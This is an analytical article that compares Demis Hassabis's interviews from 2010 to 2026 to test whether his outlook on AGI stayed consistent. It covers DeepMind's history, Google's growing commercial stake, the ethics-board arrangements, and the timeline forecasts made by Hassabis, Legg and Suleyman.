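# Demis Hassabis's interviews, 2010–2026, and how far DeepMind's stated outlook on AGI stayed the same

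## Who is Demis Hassabis, and which interviews make up the record?

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and that now develops Google's Gemini models. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He has spoken publicly since 2010 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he often says that his view of it has not changed. In the spring of 2026, the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked him in *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* whether AGI looked closer than he had once thought, and he answered "Not really". That October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine "I'm updating nearer and nearer", in a profile that Mint reprinted as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

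Both remarks are about dates, which are only one part of his outlook. Checking the rest means going back through sixteen years of interviews, which vary widely in how much of his own speech they preserve.

### From chess to DeepMind

Hassabis, who is 50, grew up in Finchley, north London. His father sold toys and his mother worked at the department store John Lewis, according to *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, Tom Whipple's 2018 profile for The Times Magazine. He took up chess at four, bought a home computer with his prize money at eight, and at 12 ranked second in the world for his age, behind Judit Polgar. In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2022 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that studying his own mistakes at chess made him wonder how a brain comes up with a move, and that a handbook on chess computers showed him how a machine did it. At about 12 he wrote his first AI program,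 which played the simpler board game Othello using the same look-ahead search as chess programs.

At 16 or 17 he co-developed Theme Park, a simulation game whose AI reacted to how each person played. It sold millions of copies. He then read computer science at Cambridge, worked for the games company Lionhead and ran his own studio, Elixir. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, a 2016 interview with Sam Byford for The Verge, he said that by the mid-2000s he felt he had gone as far as he could in trying to "sneak in AI research through the back door" of commercial games. So he took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he worked on memory and imagination.

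He told Byford that he had been planning something like DeepMind for more than 20 years, and he told Whipple that his career was "a pretty coordinated plan". Successful founders often describe their lives that way. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) provides a partial check, because he gave that interview in August 2010, when DeepMind had no results. In it, he already described his PhD as a step towards AGI and said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". The only evidence for the teenage part of the plan is his own later account.

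He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, who had researched how to measure intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business. Whipple gives its mission as "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else." The lab began with old Atari games. Its program played Pong for months without winning a point. Mint's reprint reports that at Breakout it was poor after 100 games, as good as any human after 300 and superhuman after 500.

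Hassabis became famous in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol, one of the best players in the world, at the board game Go. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that programmers had derived from grandmasters' knowledge. AlphaGo learned from examples and practice, and used what it had learned to choose which lines of play to examine more closely. In *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a program like Deep Blue examines millions of possibilities per move, AlphaGo tens of thousands, and a human champion a few hundred. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and played against itself until it was the strongest player of both Go and chess.

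AlphaFold applied machine learning to biology. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which governs what the protein does. The chain has far too many conceivable shapes for any computer to try them all. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes well enough that many called the problem solved, and DeepMind later released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) notes that they shared the award with David Baker.

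On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026), and handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu. He said the move would free him for long-term strategy and for Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as coming amid delayed models and a series of senior departures. He therefore gave his October and November 2026 interviews in a new role, though for the same employer.

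### Four terms

AGI has no agreed definition, as Kavukcuoglu conceded in an interview summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). An article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes it as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Hassabis's definition requires all human cognitive abilities.

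A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings, that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. ChatGPT and Gemini are both built on LLMs.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. In most Atari games, the player scores points constantly, so the program soon learns which actions led to them. In Go, the only signal is a win or a loss after a hundred or more moves, and the program has to work out which moves caused it. Hassabis explained this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, to Byford.

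Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling existing methods is enough to reach AGI.

### The interviews

The record begins on 12 August 2010, when the Kurzweil Library published its Skype interview with Hassabis. Two days later he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the prospect of superhuman AI. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", along with one by Legg. According to the SPE article, he got as far as "different approaches to building" in his talk, stalled, and then said "AGI".

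There is less material from the next decade. insideHPC's *Data Science 101* (2016) carries a talk he gave to the Royal Society in May 2015. The Guardian profiled him in February 2016, a month before Byford's interview, and Whipple's piece followed in December 2018. TIME profiled him in January 2023, some weeks after ChatGPT launched. That May, Tristan Bove's *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (2023) reported on Hassabis's appearance at a Wall Street Journal festival.

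By then, long podcasts had become the main format. Fridman first interviewed Hassabis in 2022, and Patel did in February 2024. In 2025, Steven Levy interviewed him for WIRED in *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*. Fridman published a second conversation that July, available as *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis also spoke at the All-In Summit that year, and The Singju Post published the session as *Demis Hassabis on AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025).

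Hassabis spoke publicly more in 2026 than ever before, but much of what he said is available only secondhand. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him after Google's developer conference in May, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) posted a campus conversation in June. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports on an April interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) relays another report of his remarks at an October summit in Dublin. Chinese news sites cover two more conversations, one in June with Semafor's Reed Albergotti in iFeng's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) and one with the investor Reid Hoffman in Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026).

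| Date | Outlet or event | Interviewer | Length | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Aug 2010 | The Kurzweil Library | Staff writer, by Skype | Short article | Selected quotations |
| 14 Aug 2010 | Singularity Summit | None (talk) | Conference talk | Video; scene in SPE |
| 22 May 2015 | Royal Society | None (talk) | Lecture | Video, via insideHPC |
| Feb 2016 | The Guardian | Staff profile | Feature | Selected quotations |
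| Mar 2016 | The Verge | Byford | About 3,000 words | Questions and answers, lightly edited |
| 15 Dec 2018 | The Times Magazine | Whipple | Feature | Selected quotations |
| 2022 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 299 | Fridman | Over two hours | Full, machine-made |
| Jan 2023 | TIME | Staff profile | Feature | Selected quotations |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | On stage | News report | Quotations in Bove |
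| Feb 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Patel | 1 hour 2 minutes | Full, edited |
| June 2025 | WIRED | Levy | Video interview | Transcript |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 475 | Fridman | About two and a half hours | Full, human-made, with a warning of errors |
| Sept 2025 | All-In Summit | David Friedberg | Stage session | Third-party transcript, The Singju Post |
| By Apr 2026 | Podcast | Stebbings | Podcast episode | Third-party transcript |
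| Apr 2026 | Y Combinator | Y Combinator host | Interview | Summary in Tom's Guide |
| May 2026 | Axios | Staff reporter | Short article | Selected quotations |
| June 2026 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | Jennifer Aaker hosting | Stage session | Automated transcript, lightly edited, with a warning of errors |
| June 2026 | Semafor, at Cannes | Reed Albergotti | Stage session | Chinese report, iFeng |
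| Oct 2026 | WSJ Magazine | Staff profile | Feature | Selected quotations, via Mint |
| Oct 2026 | AI summit, Dublin | None | Remarks | Third-hand, in Free Press Journal |
| Nov 2026 | Masters of Scale | Reid Hoffman | Podcast episode | Chinese summary, Sina |

### How far to trust each kind of text

Journalists choose what to print in a profile, so a topic's absence from one is not evidence of what Hassabis thought about it. On the dangers of AI, Whipple writes that Hassabis has "a rehearsed answer" and is "cautiously concerned but not hyperbolic". The only direct quotation from Hassabis he prints on the subject is about how much more pessimistic Hassabis would be if AI were *not* coming. Patel's episode has two consecutive chapters on governance, safety and the security of models, which together last eleven and a half minutes. Counting warnings would suggest that Hassabis had grown far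 more worried between 2018 and 2024, but most of that increase could be due to the difference in format.

Profiles can also get facts wrong. Whipple credits Hassabis's own studio with Black & White, but Hassabis told Fridman in 2022 that he was involved in the game's early stages, and Byford lists it with his work for other companies.

Interviewers' questions also changed. Byford's interview is the best text of the 2010s because he printed whole exchanges, but he never asked when AGI would come, and the term does not occur in the conversation. The closest he came was a question about phone assistants. Hassabis expected subtle improvements in two to three years and a "big step change" in perhaps five, which is not comparable to a 2026 forecast of AGI. The only figure in the 2010 interview, "at least 50 years", is not comparable either, because it is for reaching AGI by copying the brain in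 detail, a method Hassabis rejected.

Full transcripts avoid the problem of selective quotation but have smaller problems. Patel credits an editor, so his transcript is reliable for what Hassabis claimed but less reliable for how hesitantly he said it. Some hedges clearly survive, as when Hassabis calls one of his own predictions "a loose betting". In the 2025 Fridman transcript, a human transcriber typed "10 to 300 possible protein structures" where Hassabis meant 10 to the power of 300. That error is obvious, but a similar one in a range of years would be hard to spot.

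The transcript of the 2022 conversation used here was generated by software and needs the most care. It renders "Lex Fridman Podcast" as "Lux Readman podcast" and chess boards as "balls". It describes the twelve-year-old Hassabis as the second highest rated player in the world, without mentioning his age group. Worse, it does not label the speakers. A passage on benchmarks as "the big part of solving AGI" reads like Hassabis describing his research programme, but the surrounding lines suggest that Fridman was talking.

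Second-hand reports are good evidence that Hassabis discussed a subject, but not of exactly what he said. For example, he has proposed testing for AGI by giving a system only the knowledge available in a past year and seeing whether it makes Einstein's later discoveries. Free Press Journal gives the cut-off as 1911 and the target as general relativity, while Exame, summarising the WSJ profile, gives 1901 and the discoveries of 1905. He may well have used both versions, but neither article confirms this. Even accurate quotations call for some caution, because Tom's Guide reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language in 2026 to make governments and economists pay attention.

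It is fairest to compare Hassabis's answers to similar questions, such as those about when AGI will arrive or about racing. Where the early texts contain no such question, the entry for those years should be blank.

Hassabis's claim to consistency holds up on the use of AI for science, where he gave four interviewers the same answer over ten years and three changes of format. When Byford asked him in 2016 how people and machines would live together in the far future, he talked about AI research assistants rather than robots, and hoped that one might help find a new particle. In 2018 he told Whipple that AI could come to devise hypotheses and experiments and make a discovery of Nobel standard. In 2025 he told Fridman that he wanted AGI in order to help scientists with questions such as P versus NP, an unsolved problem about whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.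 In October 2026 he was still describing science as step two.

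## What did Google have at stake in DeepMind, and how did that grow?

Hassabis kept giving that same answer about science while Google's reasons for owning his lab changed a great deal. A founder looking for investors, the head of a research lab with a rich patron and an executive with a product to sell have different reasons to talk about AGI, so it matters what he and his employer stood to gain at each date.

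### The sale

Hassabis had a financial motive even in August 2010. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for the Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. He later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. The earliest statement of Hassabis's outlook was therefore also a pitch to a potential investor who wanted to hear that AGI was achievable.

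News of the sale to Google broke on 26 January 2014. That day, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported Facebook's rival interest and the unusual condition that Google set up an ethics board. The price is less certain because Google declined to disclose it. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes the technology site Re/code, which reported a price of $400 million and described the deal as largely a purchase of talent, led by Google's co-founder Larry Page. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* and Whipple both give £400 million, Hodson gives $600 million, and other press accounts give $625 million. Since £400 million was worth roughly $660 million that month, most of these look like versions of the same sum, and Re/code's figure may have had the wrong currency sign.

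Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. According to Hodson, the company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis told Whipple in 2018 that running a listed company had never appealed to him: "Then your life is just earnings calls and quarterly targets". He said that with Google as owner he could stay behind the scenes and get on with his science.

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. DeepMind would stay in London and operate as a separate entity, but could use Google's money and computing power. In the early years Google largely kept to this. It did not expect a quick profit, and at the end of 2018 DeepMind was still a separate company with 700 employees, 400 of them with PhDs.

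### The ethics board

The ethics board was the condition of the sale that drew the most attention, but outsiders learned almost nothing about it. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had ever met. In the two years after the sale, the newspaper got one on-the-record answer, from Hassabis at a press conference in January 2016. He said the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and kept its business confidential because it was an internal body.

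Hodson reported that, according to a person familiar with the deal, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. A second source said that all three founders had seats on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, Hassabis refused to be interviewed, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously, so the evidence for these terms comes from very few people.

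If the account is right, the contract had an obvious weakness, because the board's main power began only once AGI existed and someone would first have to decide that it did. The definition of AGI would then have been a legal question for Google and DeepMind as well as a scientific one.

### The attempt to win more independence

Hodson reports that in 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million overall. Alphabet could easily afford the loss, but its finance chief, Ruth Porat, had already put one loss-making project, the internet provider Google Fiber, on hold, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" too. Publicity for AlphaGo and AlphaFold protected the lab by reminding Alphabet's managers what they were paying for, and Hassabis's hold over his staff made it risky to push him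 out.

The limits of that protection became clear in November 2018, when Google announced a health division on the 8th and news came five days later that DeepMind's own health unit would join it. The unit's main product was Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

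The health unit had also had its own panel of outside reviewers, a small trial of the kind of oversight the founders wanted for AGI. The panel had no power to stop the transfer. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. According to several people who knew of the event, he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, and Suleyman had scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of that exchange. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought it had worked better than Bracken expected, because its members were free to speak in public.

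DeepMind's leaders meanwhile wanted to change the legal structure of the whole company. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they proposed options to Google including a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure non-profit groups use. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the same report, says the founders believed a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

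Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told his staff on a video call, and said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Senior Google executives would fill most of the seats, so the board could hardly act as a check on Google, whatever the earlier agreement had provided.

Hassabis has since described the relationship more warmly. When Patel asked him in 2024 whether the Brain side of the merged lab cared about safety as much as DeepMind's founders had, he said that Google's attitude to responsibility was one of the reasons for joining it in 2014. That may be true, but DeepMind spent years asking for a non-profit structure, which suggests that its leaders wanted a formal guarantee even if they trusted Google. In the same interview Hassabis still called the technology "much bigger than any one company", but he no longer had any arrangement that would put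 that principle into effect.

### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". The main consequence was a merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other big AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress, as *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported on 20 April 2023. Researchers at Brain and Google Research had invented the transformer, the neural network design that today's LLMs rely on. Hassabis took charge of the merged lab, two years after he had failed to loosen DeepMind's ties to Google.

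Gemini was the first product of the merger, and Hassabis told Patel that the name, Latin for twins, referred to the two labs. The merger also let them pool their computing power. When Patel suggested that other labs got more out of their computing power than DeepMind had with Gemini, Hassabis disagreed and added that Google would have "the most compute by far of any sort of research lab" in 2024. He gave no figures and, as a competitor, had a reason to say this. Still, it is an odd boast from someone who sold his company to stay behind the scenes, and it shows how much he now valued Google's ownership.

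He also described Google's "dozens of billion-user products" as a "unique opportunity" to put research to use. He said that labs benefit from working on real products because internal measures of progress can drift away from anything people care about. The argument is reasonable, but as head of a division with products to ship, he could not have argued otherwise. He openly acknowledged that ChatGPT had changed his plans. If chatbots had not caught on with the public, he said, DeepMind would have kept producing specialised systems such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo, and more general assistants would have come a few years later.

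DeepMind took on more of Google's product business each year. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind, partly to get new models into the app faster, according to TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization*. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's "chief AI architect". Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) says Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and report directly to Pichai, while still answering to Hassabis in his DeepMind role. By August 2026 Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

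Alphabet's capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and their equipment, is the best guide to the sums at stake. It was about $32 billion in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. In July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, the company raised its plan for the year to $195–205 billion. At that rate Alphabet spends what it paid for DeepMind in little more than a day. The total also covers search, YouTube and the cloud business, not just Hassabis's lab, but investors who ask whether the spending will pay off are asking largely about AI.

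Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, and will add $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets. Google therefore stands to gain from fast progress in AI even if Gemini falls behind.

Governments became customers too. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in April 2026 Google let the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified systems for any government use that was lawful. Over 580 of the company's staff, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider,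 and some London staff began campaigning for a union.

By then commercial priorities were also shaping the research. Gemini 3 had briefly put Google ahead of every rival in late 2025, but its successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates by August 2026. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the company had neglected coding because it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson accepted that the models needed to get better at coding. Commercial pressure also affected the lab's best-known scientific work. Engadget reports that Google had recently disbanded the AlphaFold team.

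The August 2026 handover also abolished the post of DeepMind chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president under Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that this brought the lab closer to the rest of Google, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Hassabis's memo, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), partly supports the engineers. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", so part of the handover had evidently happened earlier.

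In the same memo he told staff that AGI was "close at hand", and that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". Nolan reported that day that Alphabet's shares had fallen by around 5% on the news, although the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced his departure at the same time and investors may have minded that more. Hassabis had wanted to avoid the life of a listed company's chief executive, but changes to his job could now move Alphabet's share price.

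### Four periods

The sale, the release of ChatGPT and the August 2026 handover divide the record into four periods. The last column counts the talks, interviews and profiles in the interview table above.

| Period | Dates | Google's stake | What Hassabis needed | Items in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2010 to January 2014 | None | Investors and recruits | 2 |
| Research subsidiary | January 2014 to November 2022 | A purchase of about £400 million and yearly losses (£282 million in 2017) | A patient owner, good publicity, more independence | 5 |
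| Product lab | December 2022 to August 2026 | Its main AI model, with capital spending up from $32 billion to about $200 billion a year | Users, computing power, staff who stayed | 11 |
| Chair | From 5 August 2026 | The same, with Gemini under Kavukcuoglu | Influence over how AGI arrives, and success for Isomorphic Labs | 3 |

Google's commercial stake in DeepMind barely changed in 2021, so the failure of the ethics-board talks that year is not a better place to draw a line. Gemini did not exist yet, and the lab's public work was still mostly scientific.

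ChatGPT makes it hard to interpret changes in Hassabis's views between the second and third periods. It increased the commercial pressure on him and was also new evidence of how capable LLMs could become, so either could explain a change of mind in 2023. The best evidence of his views in the third period is the remarks that didn't help Google, such as an admission that its models lacked something important, because commercial pressure doesn't easily explain them.

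In the second period, DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI, according to Hodson, and it put its researchers' papers through layers of internal approval. The term AGI is missing from Byford's 2016 interview, and Byford may not have been the only reason. DeepMind depended on the patience of a single owner and on good publicity, so it had little to gain from naming a date for AGI.

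## When did he say AGI would arrive?

Hassabis made about ten recorded forecasts of when AGI would arrive between May 2023 and October 2026, and most of them point to 2030 or soon after. He also says that 2030 was the target when he founded DeepMind. If he is right, his forecast stayed the same through AlphaGo, ChatGPT and a sixfold rise in Alphabet's capital spending, and moved earlier by only about a year in 2026. But if in the 2010s he and his colleagues expected AGI much later than 2030, the forecast became much earlier while Google was coming to depend on AI products.

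The forecasts need to be converted to calendar years before they can be compared, because "five years away" meant 2028 in 2023 and 2031 in 2026. They also varied in firmness. Sometimes he gave a median, the year by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, but more often he gave a range without odds. A few remarks were looser still, such as his 2024 comment that he "wouldn't be surprised" to see AGI within ten years. Someone could honestly say that while thinking the chance was one in three.

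### The 20-year project

In February 2024 Patel told Hassabis that Legg's estimate was 2028 and asked for his own. Hassabis said he had no "prescribed specific numbers". He said the founders saw DeepMind in 2010 as "a 20-year project" and that they were on track, which he found "kind of amazing" because such projects usually stay 20 years away. When Levy suggested in 2025 that DeepMind was 15 years into a 20-year mission, Hassabis replied that they were "pretty much dead on track".

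Both remarks are recollections, and he made them when the plan seemed to be working. In the same interview with Patel, he described his doctoral research, which found that human memory rebuilds the past from familiar pieces. "It's not a videotape", he said. His own memory of 2010 may be inaccurate for the same reason.

A founder can also plan a 20-year project while privately doubting that he will finish on time, so the project's length isn't a forecast. Hassabis has said something close to this. At Stanford in May 2026, he told the university's president, Jonathan Levin, that the founders were "planning for success" even though it "seemed very improbable" 15 or 20 years earlier (McDowell, 2026). He may have meant that it seemed improbable to everyone else, but if he thought so too, his median estimate was later than the planned date of 2030.

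Legg's forecast is better documented. In December 2009, before DeepMind existed, the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, and was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin got this from another writer, but Legg later confirmed the substance himself. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was once again leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war.

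A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean later than the mode, the single most likely year. The median lies between them. If the mean is *m* years away and the mode is *p* years away, the median is the cube root of *m* × *m* × *p*. At the end of 2011, the mean of mid-2028 was 16.5 years away and the mode of mid-2025 was 13.5 years away, so the median was 15.4 years away, or about 2027. Counting from an earlier year hardly changes that. The same distribution gives a roughly two in three chance of AGI before 2030.

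When DeepMind began, its co-founder Legg expected AGI in the 2020s, probably somewhat before the 20-year project was due to end. He could publish a date before the company existed because he based it on estimates of how fast computers would become, starting with a prediction that machines capable of 10^18 calculations per second would be commonplace by 2020. Hassabis told Patel that Legg "always thought in terms of compute curves", comparing them very loosely with the number of neurons and synapses in the brain. Such a forecast depends on the whole computer industry and very little on what one laboratory does.

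On Stebbings's podcast in 2026, Hassabis credited Legg with the forecast, so the documents are evidence of what Legg believed. They show that Hassabis chose to start a company with someone who expected AGI by about 2027, which makes his story of a 20-year plan quite plausible, but they don't show how likely Hassabis thought that was.

In his 2011 post, Legg made an interim prediction that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI". It would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, rather than having them programmed in, and could solve simple problems it had not seen before. At the end of 2019, DeepMind's best-known systems were still specialists such as AlphaZero. Progress therefore seems to have been behind his schedule, but he did not change his date for AGI.

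Legg did become more specific about what his date refers to. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, from full AGI, which can also produce things like new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so between about 2031 and 2034. According to Inc. Russia, he raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November 2026, after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which other researchers had yet to check. Hassabis's standard for AGI is closer to Legg's full version. Measured by that standard, Legg's published date may be later than Hassabis's, although people usually consider Legg the more bullish founder.

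Hassabis also had doubts in the early years that the phrase "on track" leaves out. He told Levin that when DeepMind's program was losing at Pong 21–0 and the money was running out, he wondered if they were "10 years too early", or even 20. Adding that delay to the original plan would have meant AGI in 2040 or 2050. He was probably questioning whether the field was ready for reinforcement learning on raw pixels, not revising a date for AGI. Still, his confidence evidently depended on results.

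Another remark from the Stanford conversation makes the claim to be on track harder to interpret. Hassabis said that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that this would have taken perhaps ten years longer than the commercial race is taking. If the founders' 20-year estimate assumed this slower path, the race should have brought AGI forward to about 2020, and it did not. Either they assumed a fast path all along, or the research went more slowly than they expected and the race made up the lost time. In the second case, the 2030 date survived because two errors cancelled out, so its survival would be weak evidence of foresight.

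### "At least a couple of decades"

In December 2016 Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, said that AGI was at least a couple of decades away, which would mean 2036 or later. Press coverage of the remark called him DeepMind's chief executive, so his forecast is easy to mistake for one by Hassabis.

Suleyman's estimate at the end of 2016 that AGI was 20 or more years away does not fit the account of DeepMind's founding. If all three founders were working to a 20-year plan, they had 14 years left. Suleyman, whose best-known work at DeepMind was on health care, may have disagreed with Legg's forecast. The lab may also have lost confidence in its plan, though that would be odd in the year of AlphaGo's victory.

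He may equally have been trying to reassure people. Hodson described a wariness about scaring the public, which gave DeepMind a reason to prefer a distant date. By 2023 Hassabis's lab was competing for users, staff and computing power, and a near date helps with all three. At some point between 2016 and 2023, then, the incentive shifted from giving a later date to giving an earlier one, and he could have gone from saying "a couple of decades" to "a few years" without changing his private belief.

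The texts from the 2010s are much less useful for Hassabis himself, because neither Byford's interview nor the 2010 interview contains a comparable forecast. If Hassabis had said in the middle of the decade that AGI was decades away, that would count against his claim to consistency far more than Suleyman's remark does.

### From "a few years" to "two to three"

On 2 May 2023, less than two weeks after Google announced that he would run its merged AI lab, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal festival that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove quotes him explaining that recent progress had been "pretty incredible", that he saw no reason for it to slow down and that it might even accelerate. If "a few" means three, his range runs from 2026 to 2033. The year 2026 has arrived without AGI, but the range is so wide that his forecast can hardly be called wrong.

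Nine months later he told Patel that he would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade", which means by early 2034. In the same answer he mentioned the 20-year project, which pointed to 2030. The term "AGI-like" also made the claim less precise.

In 2025 he began to attach odds. In March he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. In June he told Levy there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years, and in July he told Fridman there was a 50% chance in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say". In December, according to Tom's Guide, he again estimated five to ten years in an interview with Axios.

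These answers cannot all be literally true. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2030, half of the probability falls before a 2030 to 2035 window opens. Hassabis probably had one rough idea, something like "around 2030 and perhaps a good deal later", and gave different dates depending on the question. Levy said that 15 years into a 20-year mission must mean AGI was five years away, and Fridman opened by telling Hassabis that he had estimated AGI by 2030. Hassabis softened both dates, extending Levy's five years to ten and giving Fridman's date only an even chance. That is to his credit, since an executive trying to excite investors could have agreed.

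In another interview, discussed in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis said that AGI was "probably three to five years away". The post calls this remarkable because he had just described current systems as "pretty far away" from the inventiveness he required of an AGI, such as coming up with relativity from what Einstein knew. The objection is fair, because his forecast depended on solving several problems he had listed as unsolved, and he offered no way to estimate how long that would take. The interview's date is uncertain, so the years he meant are unclear. They would be 2028–2030 if he spoke at the start of 2025 and 2029–2031 if he spoke a year later.

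His statements in the first half of 2026 are more consistent than those of 2025, at least from April onwards. Free Press Journal notes that news outlets reported longer timelines from his appearances at Davos and at an AI summit in India in February, and says the exact path of his forecasts is disputed. In the spring he told Stebbings that AGI did not really look closer than he had once thought. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), he said in an April interview that AGI was very likely within five years and that computing power was the main bottleneck.

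In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. He attributed this to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At Stanford the same month he said AGI was a few years away, "plus or minus a year" from what was clearly 2030, though the transcription software wrote "20, 30".

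The Stanford transcript, the Axios interview and the WSJ profile's summary of his view earlier in the year all describe the same window, 2029 to 2031, in different words. 澎湃新闻 reports the Stanford forecast as three to five years with an error of no more than a year, and treats it as narrower than the April one. But 2030 plus or minus a year is already three to five years from May 2026, so the Chinese version applies the margin of error twice.

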